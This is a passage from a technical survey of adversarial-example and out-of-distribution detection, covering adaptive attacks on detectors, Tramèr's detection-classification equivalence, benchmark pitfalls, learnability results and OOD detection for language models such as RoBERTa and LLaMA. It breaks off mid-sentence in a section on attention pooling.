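Ma and colleagues tested LID against an attack designed to evade it. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images when LID was measured at a single layer, and on all of them when it was measured at every layer. They concluded that such attacks do not make detection harder. But the failure rate doesn't show whether the detector is robust or the attack is weak. Carlini and Wagner had already warned that the most obvious way to adapt an attack to a detector often makes the detector look much stronger than it is.

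Defences continued to fail after adaptive testing became standard. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. The thirteen included detectors and other kinds of defence. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that would have defeated them all, and they argue that this kind of test cannot be automated. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) had written the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because few defences had withstood adaptive attacks, despite a great deal of work.

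### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a robust detector can build a robust classifier from it. This gives readers a way to judge claims of robust detection without relying on failed attacks, which may prove little.

Here a detector is a classifier that may also reject its input. It is robust on a normal input x, up to distance ε, if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered input within distance ε of x. Requiring it to classify x correctly rules out a detector that rejects everything. An ordinary classifier can't reject inputs, so it is robust up to a given distance if it correctly classifies every input within that distance of x.

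Given a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that does the following with an input x̂:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

This classifier is robust up to ε/2 on every x for which the detector is robust up to ε. To see why, take any x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is also within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input x′ first, but then

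d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector's label for x′ is correct too. Step 3 never applies. If the detector is robust on 90% of normal inputs at distance ε, the new classifier is therefore robust on at least 90% at distance ε/2. It is also at least as accurate on unaltered inputs.

Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits each binary digit three times, so that every valid message is 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because turning one valid message into the other takes three. It can correct only one error, by choosing the nearest valid message, so 110 becomes 111.

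A similar proof works in the other direction. We can turn a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector by rejecting x̂ whenever some input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose this detector accepted an x̂ within ε of x and gave it a wrong label. Every input within ε/2 of x̂ would then get the same wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, which is a contradiction. However, the detector also rejects normal inputs on which the classifier isn't robust.

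Neither construction is practical, because searching every input within ε/2 is an intractable optimisation problem for a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly rule out a robust detector existing without a fast robust classifier. Tramèr's case for suspicion also depends on the claim that unlimited computing time when a classifier is used would not help much with robustness. The evidence is that robustness seems to be limited by data. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones. The construction uses the detector unchanged, so it needs no additional training data.

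A very strong detection result therefore implies either a breakthrough in classification or a mistake. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For most of them, the share of inputs on which the detector is robust had to come from other reported figures:

robust share ≥ 1 − false alarm rate − miss rate − classifier's ordinary error rate

For example, a detector for CIFAR-10 had a false alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and an ordinary error rate of 5%, which gives at least 56%. The best classifier known to Tramèr was robust on 10% of images at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers better than any then known, including the three main detectors in this section:

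| Detector | Data | Implied robust accuracy at half the distance | Best classifier at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | Handwritten digits | at least 99% | 72% |
| Layer-wise Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |

The comparison treats results on fixed attacks as if they were worst-case results. Lee and colleagues tested only fixed attacks. The last row means that their AUROCs almost certainly do not extend to every possible alteration of the same size, but it doesn't mean that the AUROCs are wrong for the attacks they tested.

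Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theory closely. One classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. A separately developed detector had a proven 37% at 8 levels. So being able to reject inputs helps a defender, but only by doubling the size of the change it can withstand at about the same accuracy.

The theorem has limits besides the slow search. The step of the proof that uses d(x, x′) requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, which change one small area of an image without restriction, have no obvious such distance. The comparison also needs an up-to-date baseline. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), larger models and large synthetic datasets have since raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a plateau near 90%. Finally,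 the theorem covers only alterations within a fixed distance of a normal input, so it doesn't apply to detecting unfamiliar images.

### Evaluations from 2026

Recent evaluations show that detectors can perform much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. Borji studied images altered so heavily that they look like coloured noise, although the classifier still gives them their original label with full confidence. On a ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis distance flagged all of these images. When the attacker took the distance into account, it flagged none, and the attack worked as well as before. The result was the same for a detector fitted to different data, so keeping the detector's parameters secret would not have helped.

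In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors, adapting each attack to the detector's own score. They set every threshold to allow about 5% false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a simplified Mahalanobis distance, which ignores how features vary together, missed every altered image, and softmax confidence missed 99.4%. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC below 0.01, so altered images nearly always scored as more normal than unaltered ones.

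They also built a detector for these conditions, a second network called the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images altered to fool both networks. The anomaly score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.791, far above the alternatives, but it missed 57% of altered images. Nearly all the gain came from training on adaptive attacks, since the AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.010 in an ablation without this training.

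This claim easily passes Tramèr's test, so it is believable, though the result is well below what the theory allows. Subtracting the classifier's error rate (7%), the false alarm rate (5.6%) and the miss rate (57.2%) from 100% leaves a robust share of about 30%, with each pixel changed by up to 8 brightness levels. Tramèr gives 79% for the best classifier in 2021 at 4 levels.

The verifier also often missed a type of attack it was not trained on. Its training used attacks that limit the change to each pixel. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead limited the total size of the change across the image, the verifier missed 95.6% of altered CIFAR-10 images and 94.5% of altered house numbers. They do not explain why it missed only 37.6% on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs.

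### Attackers who do not adapt

Detection can work very well against attackers who don't know that a detector exists or who reuse a published attack, and many attackers may fit that description. The detector in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) was about 99.87% accurate on seven standard attacks. Detectors also work on some attacks that were missing from their training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a detector trained only on PGD also worked on four other attacks, though better on some than on others.

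An attacker without access to the classifier may alter images to fool a different network, hoping they will fool this one too. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found LID ineffective on such images, so even an unsophisticated attacker might get past it. CADet did better in similar tests, where the attacks targeted a separate classifier. Detection also depends on the network. When Borji applied the Mahalanobis distance to a small vision transformer, it flagged only 43% to 50% of the heavily altered images, even though the attack was not adaptive.

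False alarms can limit a detector's value even when it catches most attacks. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the Mahalanobis distance detected typical attacks on radiology images well but raised more false alarms than the paper's proposed noise-based method. Ordinary image processing can also resemble an attack. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that looked for shifts in the outputs of several deepfake classifiers. It failed because JPEG compression, which most images on the internet have been through, produced the same shifts as an attack.

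## How far the benchmark results can be trusted

Even when nobody is attacking a detector, it can do well in one test and badly in another. Zhang and colleagues compared the test set-ups of more than 100 recent papers and found that the papers did not consistently use the same OOD datasets. They therefore retested about 40 methods under the same conditions in their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, and found that no method came first in every test.

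### Rankings across data and networks

These are the AUROCs for five of the methods:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
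| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH deletes a large share of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest before the network computes its logits. It was the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours did best on CIFAR-10 but did worse than softmax confidence on ImageNet's near-OOD images.

The ImageNet results come from a ResNet-50. On two vision transformers, ASH did much worse and the relative Mahalanobis distance did better. The transformers were about five percentage points more accurate than the ResNet-50 at classification, but they had no clear advantage in detection. The plain Mahalanobis distance also looks worse here than in Müller and Hein's later comparison of 44 ImageNet models, where it made fewer mistakes on average than softmax confidence.

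Newer methods haven't settled which detector is best. *RankOOD* (2025) introduces a detector that had the second-best average on CIFAR-100 but ranked in the top four on only four of the six OOD collections. The choice of detector may matter less with very strong networks, as Barkley and colleagues found for their two detectors.

All these figures also depend on what the normal test images look like. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes to the normal test data, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 0.10 for most methods, and from 0.760 to 0.608 for softmax confidence. A detector like this might flag scans from a hospital's new machine even if the classifier still diagnosed them correctly.

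### Tuning on the data used for the test

Many detectors have adjustable settings, and choosing them on the OOD data used for the test inflates the results. Zhang and colleagues chose settings on separate validation images, from categories that don't appear in the OOD test sets. With settings chosen this way, the version of Lee and colleagues' detector that combines layers did much worse on CIFAR-10 than the plain distance, with AUROCs of 0.604 for near OOD and 0.739 for far OOD. Combining layers had helped a great deal in Lee and colleagues' own tests, where they tuned the detector on the same OOD collection they tested it on. The two studies used different networks and mostly different OOD collections, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal.

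The effect of combining layers varied across the individual collections listed in *RankOOD*. With 200 ImageNet classes as normal data, combining layers raised the AUROC on textures from 0.793 to 0.807 but lowered it on iNaturalist plants from 0.750 to 0.622.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares the usual protocol with one that holds out the OOD collection under test. The usual protocol gave better results for all 11 ImageNet networks and all six CIFAR-100 architectures. If each protocol were equally likely to give the better result, the chance of the usual one doing so on all 11 ImageNet networks would be 1 in 2,048. The likely cause is that a detector fitted with examples from one collection can learn to recognise that collection, which is easier than recognising unfamiliar images in general.

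### Normal objects in the abnormal images

An OOD collection can also contain the very things the classifier knows. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of the collections commonly used with ImageNet. They counted how many showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases:

| OOD collection | Images with an ImageNet object |
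|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the categories match ImageNet classes, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay". Other images happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class. The "striped" category of Textures, for example, often shows zebras.

Such images penalise good classifiers. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. A vision transformer identified the oranges with high confidence, so the test counted the image as a missed anomaly. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted that as a detection.

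A perfect detector would accept every image with an ImageNet object, so on Species it would appear to miss 57% of the anomalies. The AUROC suffers too. Suppose a share p of the supposedly abnormal images have the same scores as normal ones, and the detector separates the rest from normal images with an AUROC of A. The measured AUROC is then

(1 − p) · A + p/2

With the 41.6% contamination found in SSB-hard, even a perfect detector would score only 0.79. The true effect is probably smaller, since a detector may still give an abnormal score to an image with a small orange in one corner. But SSB-hard is one of only two near-OOD collections for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, so contamination probably explains some of the low near-OOD figures in the first table.

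Contamination can also hide differences between methods. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the share of images that a vision transformer accepted by mistake fell by 25.6 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance.

They then built a cleaner collection, NINCO (short for "no ImageNet class objects"), and inspected all 5,879 images themselves. Many of the eleven detection methods they tested on it did not consistently improve on softmax confidence. They excluded any image with a visible ImageNet object, even in the background, so NINCO doesn't test whether a detector would flag the flying fox despite the oranges.

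### Reporting only far shifts

Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, but testing only on far OOD data can overstate their performance. Most of the datasets in earlier papers would count as far OOD under the grouping used by Zhang and colleagues, who found that progress on near OOD data had been slower.

The choice of test collections can reverse a conclusion. On ImageNet's far collections, nearest neighbours scored 0.050 higher in AUROC than softmax confidence, but on the near collections they scored 0.049 lower. Someone who tested only far shifts would have recommended nearest neighbours, even though they do worse on near shifts, which are harder to detect.

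The contaminated images in SSB-hard can't be the whole reason, because the same reversal appears on NINCO. In Müller and Hein's comparison, the nearest-neighbour method accepted fewer OOD images than softmax confidence on average across five collections, but more on NINCO alone.

### When anomalies are rare

Abnormal inputs may be much rarer in practice than in a benchmark. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are abnormal, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 10% of the normal ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only 8.8% of its alarms are real.

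If π is the share of inputs that are abnormal, t the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall from 10% to 0.96%. If the scores of normal and abnormal inputs follow bell curves of the same width, this tenfold improvement raises the AUROC only from 0.981 to 0.998. Few detectors in this field reach even 0.981 on near-OOD data.

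Whether 8.8% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged input. A doctor who reviews the 1,085 flagged scans will see 95 of the 100 abnormal ones and miss the five among the other 8,915. But a service that refuses to process flagged inputs would turn away a tenth of its ordinary users.

Many detectors do much worse than the one in this example. Li and colleagues tested softmax confidence and three similar scores on 14 ImageNet models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. On average, the scores missed more than 60% of OOD images. With 100 anomalies in 10,000 inputs, a detector like this would raise fewer than 40 real alarms and 495 false ones.

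### What can be learned from normal data alone

Better tests would show how well existing detectors work, but not whether a detector could work on every kind of anomaly. Zhen Fang, Yixuan Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this mathematically. Let R_in be a rule's error rate on normal inputs and R_out its error rate on abnormal ones. If a share α of inputs is abnormal, the overall error is

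R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

The algorithm gets only normal examples and doesn't know α. Detection is "learnable" for a set of situations, each with its own normal and abnormal data, if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error the available rules allow as the number of examples grows. The same bound on the remaining gap must hold for every situation in the set.

When normal and abnormal data overlap, a detector cannot learn the best rule from normal examples alone. Suppose normal inputs are 1 or 2 with equal probability, abnormal inputs are 2 or 3 with equal probability, and a fraction α of all inputs are abnormal. The best rule accepts 1 and rejects 3, but whether it should accept 2 depends on α. Accepting 2 gives an overall error of α/2 and rejecting it gives (1 − α)/2, so accepting is better only when α is below one half. The normal examples contain no information about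 α. Zhen Fang and colleagues prove that if any combination of normal and abnormal data may occur, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial set of rules.

Detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap. Their second theorem concerns the VC dimension of a set of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees that ordinary learning succeeds when there are labelled examples of every class. But the theorem shows that detection is not learnable if the VC dimension is finite, every input is one that some rule would flag, and there is no limit to how many different inputs a rule can accept.

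For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, because each pixel has a finite number of values. But the journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves a similar impossibility result for the AUROC that applies to finite sets of inputs too. If any input could turn out to be the most abnormal, and the comparisons between pairs of scores have VC dimension d, detection is not learnable once there are at least

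(28d + 14) · log(14d + 7)

possible inputs. For d = 10 this is about 1,470, a tiny number compared with all the pictures that 32 by 32 pixels can form.

The positive results apply only to restricted sets of anomalies. If only finitely many normal distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each normal distribution, a single rule can come as close as required to the best performance both on the normal data and on every kind of abnormal data that might accompany it. Zhen Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the normal ones in subject and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

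Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found these results hard to square with the reasonable performance of detectors in practice. They loosened the definition so that the number of examples needed may differ from one situation to the next. Even then, detection is not always learnable when the only assumption is that normal and abnormal data don't overlap. It becomes learnable with some further assumptions:

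| Assumption in addition to no overlap | Learnable? | With one sample size for all situations? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance between normal and abnormal data | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited width |
| A smooth density for the normal or the abnormal data | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited width |
| A convex normal region and a continuous normal distribution | Yes | No |

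The second row has a simple algorithm, nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1. If every abnormal input is more than a distance τ from every possible normal one, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It then never accepts an abnormal input, and it rejects fewer normal ones as the training examples cover more of the normal region.

The rule needs at least 3.9 billion examples to cover a ten-dimensional cube whose sides are 10τ long. Real representations vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, so it may need far fewer in practice.

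The minimum distance is also a strong assumption. Garov and Chaudhuri cite ImageNet and ImageNet-O as a benchmark with this kind of separation, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in a fifth of ImageNet-O's images.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object to detectors built on a classifier trained only on the normal classes, because this training doesn't require the classifier to learn features that distinguish other things from those classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. But its representations of dogs were almost the same as those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

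To measure how common this problem is, they trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet representations from OOD ones, using labelled examples of both. They treated its remaining error as error that no detector using those representations could avoid. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a linear classifier can miss a curved boundary that another method, such as nearest neighbours, might follow.

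They also found that the Mahalanobis distance makes errors because it counts irrelevant directions along with the useful ones. Keeping only the most useful principal components, chosen with the help of the OOD data, raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average across four networks. For the two vision transformers, this removed nearly all of the avoidable error. But the components that helped with one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer could not have chosen them in advance.

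Confidence scores can also mislead, because many ImageNet pictures show several objects and a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give them. When Li and colleagues used only these pictures as normal data, uncertainty scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also report that such scores do no better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures. This second result is weaker evidence, because images in that category often show zebras, which a classifier is right to label "zebra" with confidence.

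Modelling the normal data more accurately doesn't necessarily improve detection either. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a ResNet-50's ImageNet representations and gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike. The fit to normal data got worse, but detection steadily improved. Müller and Hein, however, found that a better Gaussian fit came with better detection when the vectors were normalised.

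### Saying what the anomalies look like

The reason a good model of normal data isn't enough follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that an input x is abnormal are

[π / (1 − π)] · [p(x | abnormal) / p(x | normal)]

A model of normal data estimates how likely an input is among normal data, but not how likely it is among anomalies. Knowing where the anomalies lie improves detection, but a wrong assumption about them can ruin it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal inputs drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their distance from the normal mean gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them by value, with higher values treated as more abnormal, gives 0.921. If the anomalies were centred on −2 instead, ranking by value would give 0.079, while distance would still give 0.855.

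Researchers can add such knowledge during training. In outlier exposure, the classifier also trains on a set of auxiliary OOD images and learns to give every class the same probability for them:

loss = E_normal[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_outlier[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

Here E is an average over the images, ℓ is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label, u gives all classes equal probability, and α now sets the weight of the outliers. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, Zhang and colleagues found that this method raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.803 for ordinary softmax confidence to 0.883, the highest of any method, though one of the two near-OOD collections was similar to the auxiliary images. On far OOD, the AUROC rose only from 0.778 to 0.814, and several methods without auxiliary images did better.

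Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on the classes it was trained to recognize. Li and colleagues found that it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of those classes. The classifier had learned to give uncertain predictions for a wide range of images, including some it should have classified. The loss can be small on unaltered images. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

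Giving the classifier an extra "anything else" class answers Li and colleagues' objection most directly, but it depends just as heavily on the examples used to train that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

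A large pretrained network avoids part of the problem because its training encouraged it to learn about much more than the normal classes. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, Barkley and colleagues' local detector had an AUROC of 0.943 on the frozen large DINOv3 model, close to the results of fine-tuned networks. Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining generally helps. But in their tests on a hard near-OOD collection for ImageNet, the linear classifier had an AUROC below 0.95 even when it used the largest DINOv2 model and was trained on labelled examples of the anomalies.

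## Detecting unfamiliar text

Most of the detectors described so far were built for image classifiers, which take inputs of a fixed size and are trained on labelled examples. Text often varies in length and has no labels. A chatbot request may be four words long and a news article a thousand, so scores are computed from different numbers of token vectors. The reference set may also mix football, weather and court reports without labelling them, so there are no class means to measure distance from. A summarisation or translation model has no classes at all, unless each of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary is treated as a class.

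### Changes of source and changes of meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates semantic shift from background shift. In a semantic shift, the right answer is not one of the known classes, as when someone asks for an account balance from a system that can only make transfers. In a background shift, the task stays the same but the topic, style or source changes. For example, a model that judges whether film reviews are positive might receive restaurant reviews.

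Detectors based on a classifier's confidence worked better for semantic shifts, while detectors that estimate the text's probability worked better for background shifts. The probability-based detectors missed repetitive text and small changes, and the confidence-based ones missed most of the deliberately difficult examples.

Whether fine-tuning helps also depends on the kind of shift. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) tracked language models as they learned a classification task. Their accuracy on the task rose, but detection of non-semantic shifts got steadily worse. Probes (small classifiers trained on the representations) also became less accurate at recovering sentence length and detecting swapped words. These features matter little for the task but can help distinguish one source of text from another.

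### Unfamiliar user requests

Requests to digital assistants are a common test of semantic shift. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) used three datasets of these requests in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. CLINC150, the dataset with the most intents, has 150 known ones, such as asking about the weather, and 1,000 test requests that fit none of them. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, to recognise the intents, then applied Lee and colleagues' score with one mean per intent and a covariance shared across intents.

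On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for softmax confidence. With each threshold set to catch 95% of unknown requests, the distance also flagged 6.8% of the known ones, compared with 11.6% for softmax confidence. The distance also did better on the other two collections.

Fine-tuning made the representations well suited to this score. The average cosine similarity between a request and the mean of its intent was 0.96, and the means of different intents were almost perpendicular. Known requests therefore lay close to a subspace of about 150 dimensions, far fewer than the full representation has. Unknown requests stood out in the remaining directions, where known requests varied little, as images of house numbers did in Kamoi and Kobayashi's image classifier. RoBERTa without fine-tuning did not show this pattern.

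Using a single mean for all intents made little difference and was more stable with small training sets, but labels had still shaped the representation during fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) uses no labels. It computes a Mahalanobis distance at every layer and builds a detector from those distances.

On CLINC150, Barkley and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.767 for that approach with frozen BERT. Training BERT further on unlabelled requests, to fill in hidden words and to tell the requests apart from other text, raised it to 0.821. Their own label-free distance, computed from the average token vector, gave 0.791 with frozen BERT and 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The larger model closed much of the gap to the 0.984 that Podolskiy and colleagues achieved with labels, but its score was still well below that.

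Some of the worst errors in Podolskiy and colleagues' tests were labelling mistakes, such as a request for today's forecast that was marked as unknown. In others, the detector failed to distinguish an unknown request from a known one with a similar meaning. For example, it accepted "read my friend's text message" because sending a text message was a known intent.

### Combining layers with data depth

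Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, doubted that the last layer contains everything a detector needs. Their detector, TRUSTED, averages an input's vectors over all layers, which is possible because every layer of these models has the same width. It then compares this average with the training examples that the classifier puts in the same class.

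The comparison uses data depth, a measure of how central a point is among other points:

depth(x) = average over directions u of min(F_u(x), 1 − F_u(x))

Here F_u(x) is the share of training examples that lie no further along the direction u than x, and the detector draws the directions at random. Suppose 40% of the examples lie below the input along one direction and 97% along another. The smaller of F_u(x) and 1 − F_u(x) is 0.40 for the first direction and 0.03 for the second, so the depth is their average, 0.215. A central input has a depth near 0.5, and an input that lies outside the range of the examples along every direction has a depth of 0.

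Data depth doesn't assume that the data is Gaussian or require inverting a covariance matrix. But it doesn't magnify small deviations in directions where the data varies little, because these deviations hardly change an input's rank along most random directions.

Colombo and colleagues tested film reviews, newsgroup posts and questions as normal data, with other collections as OOD. Over 1,440 combinations of data, model and training stage, the average AUROCs were:

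| Score | Last layer | Average of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.938 | 0.812 |
| Data depth | 0.926 | 0.970 (TRUSTED) |

Averaging the layers helped only when combined with data depth. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the averaged vectors are too far from Gaussian for the Mahalanobis distance to work well. TRUSTED was not always better than the last-layer Mahalanobis distance. With questions as normal data, its AUROC was 0.976, against 0.990 for the Mahalanobis distance.

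In Colombo and colleagues' experiments, longer fine-tuning usually made detection worse, even though the classifiers showed no sign of overfitting after 20,000 steps. This seems to contradict Podolskiy and colleagues, who found fine-tuning essential. The results probably differ because the studies tested different kinds of shift. Colombo's OOD texts came from different collections, so general features such as style and length could distinguish them, while Podolskiy's unknown requests to an assistant differed from known ones mainly in meaning.

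### LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters

The same contrast appears in much larger models. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested four sizes of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. They represented each text by its last token's vector, the only one that can draw on the whole text in this type of model.

With film reviews or newsgroup posts as normal data and unrelated collections as OOD, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.991 for every size, without any fine-tuning. For a harder test, they took requests about banking or travel and treated half of the intents as normal and the other half as OOD:

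| Model | Banking | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, frozen | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| 13 billion, frozen | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| 30 billion, frozen | 0.895 | 0.926 |
| 65 billion, frozen | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned | 0.958 | 0.980 |

Among the frozen models, the largest did best, but the 30-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 13-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the known intents helped more than making it nine times larger. On the unrelated collections, where the AUROC was already near its maximum, fine-tuning changed it by only 0.002.

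The method of fine-tuning also affected detection. Liu and colleagues compared the usual method of adding a classification layer with training the model to write the class name as text, which is close to its original task of predicting the next token. On film reviews, the model that wrote class names overfitted less, and distance-based detection continued to work well as training continued. Detection was consistently worse with a classification layer.

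When normal examples are scarce, a simpler score can work better than the Mahalanobis distance. With one example per banking intent, cosine similarity to the normal examples gave an AUROC of 0.905, while the Mahalanobis distance gave 0.5. Each example was its own class mean, so there was no variation within classes from which to estimate a covariance.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine similarity to isotropy, meaning that LLaMA's vectors point in many different directions. The average cosine similarity between two banking requests was 0.55 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 0.999 in RoBERTa. LLaMA's vectors are therefore much more spread out than RoBERTa's, but they are still far from isotropic, since evenly spread vectors would average about 0.

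### Many topics and one Gaussian

A text generator has no classes, so the usual Gaussian score describes all normal text with a single mean. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) object in *RAINPROOF* that this misrepresents text that forms several clusters, and they found several clusters when they plotted the representations of translation models. The mean can fall in an empty gap between clusters, for example between sports and medical articles.

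Their detector, RAINPROOF, uses the model's output probabilities instead of its hidden representations. At each step of writing, the generator assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. RAINPROOF averages these distributions over the whole output, which gives one distribution p(x) for each input x. It does the same for a reference set of normal inputs and takes the distance to the closest one:

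S(x) = min_r distance(p(r), p(x))

One of the distances they use is the Fisher-Rao distance:

distance(p, q) = (2/π) · arccos( Σ_i √(p_i q_i) )

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the distance between (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) is about 0.42. Because the score is the minimum distance to the reference texts, a medical article has to resemble only one of them, not the mean of all topics.

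The version that worked best uses the Rényi divergence, which can give more weight to improbable tokens. Darrin and colleagues also tried a version without reference texts, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. These are the AUROCs, with the Rényi divergence in the last two columns:

| Unfamiliar input | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | RAINPROOF, no reference set | RAINPROOF, reference set |
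|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another language, such as Catalan for a Spanish translator | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Another domain, such as medical text | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Another kind of dialogue | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| German for BLOOMZ | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The Mahalanobis distance did worse than RAINPROOF on other domains, which is consistent with the criticism. But it was nearly as good on dialogue, and it did better than the reference-set version of RAINPROOF on other languages, so a single Gaussian can be useful even when it describes the data badly. No detector worked well on BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model not specifically trained on German.

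RAINPROOF doesn't need access to a model's internal layers, which companies often keep private, but it does need the full output probabilities. It can score an input only after the model has written a response.

### Pooling with attention

Unusual tokens can cancel out when a detector averages their vectors. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance between averages can't separate them.

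AP-OOD keeps the form of the Mahalanobis distance but changes how it averages. The squared distance is a sum over directions:

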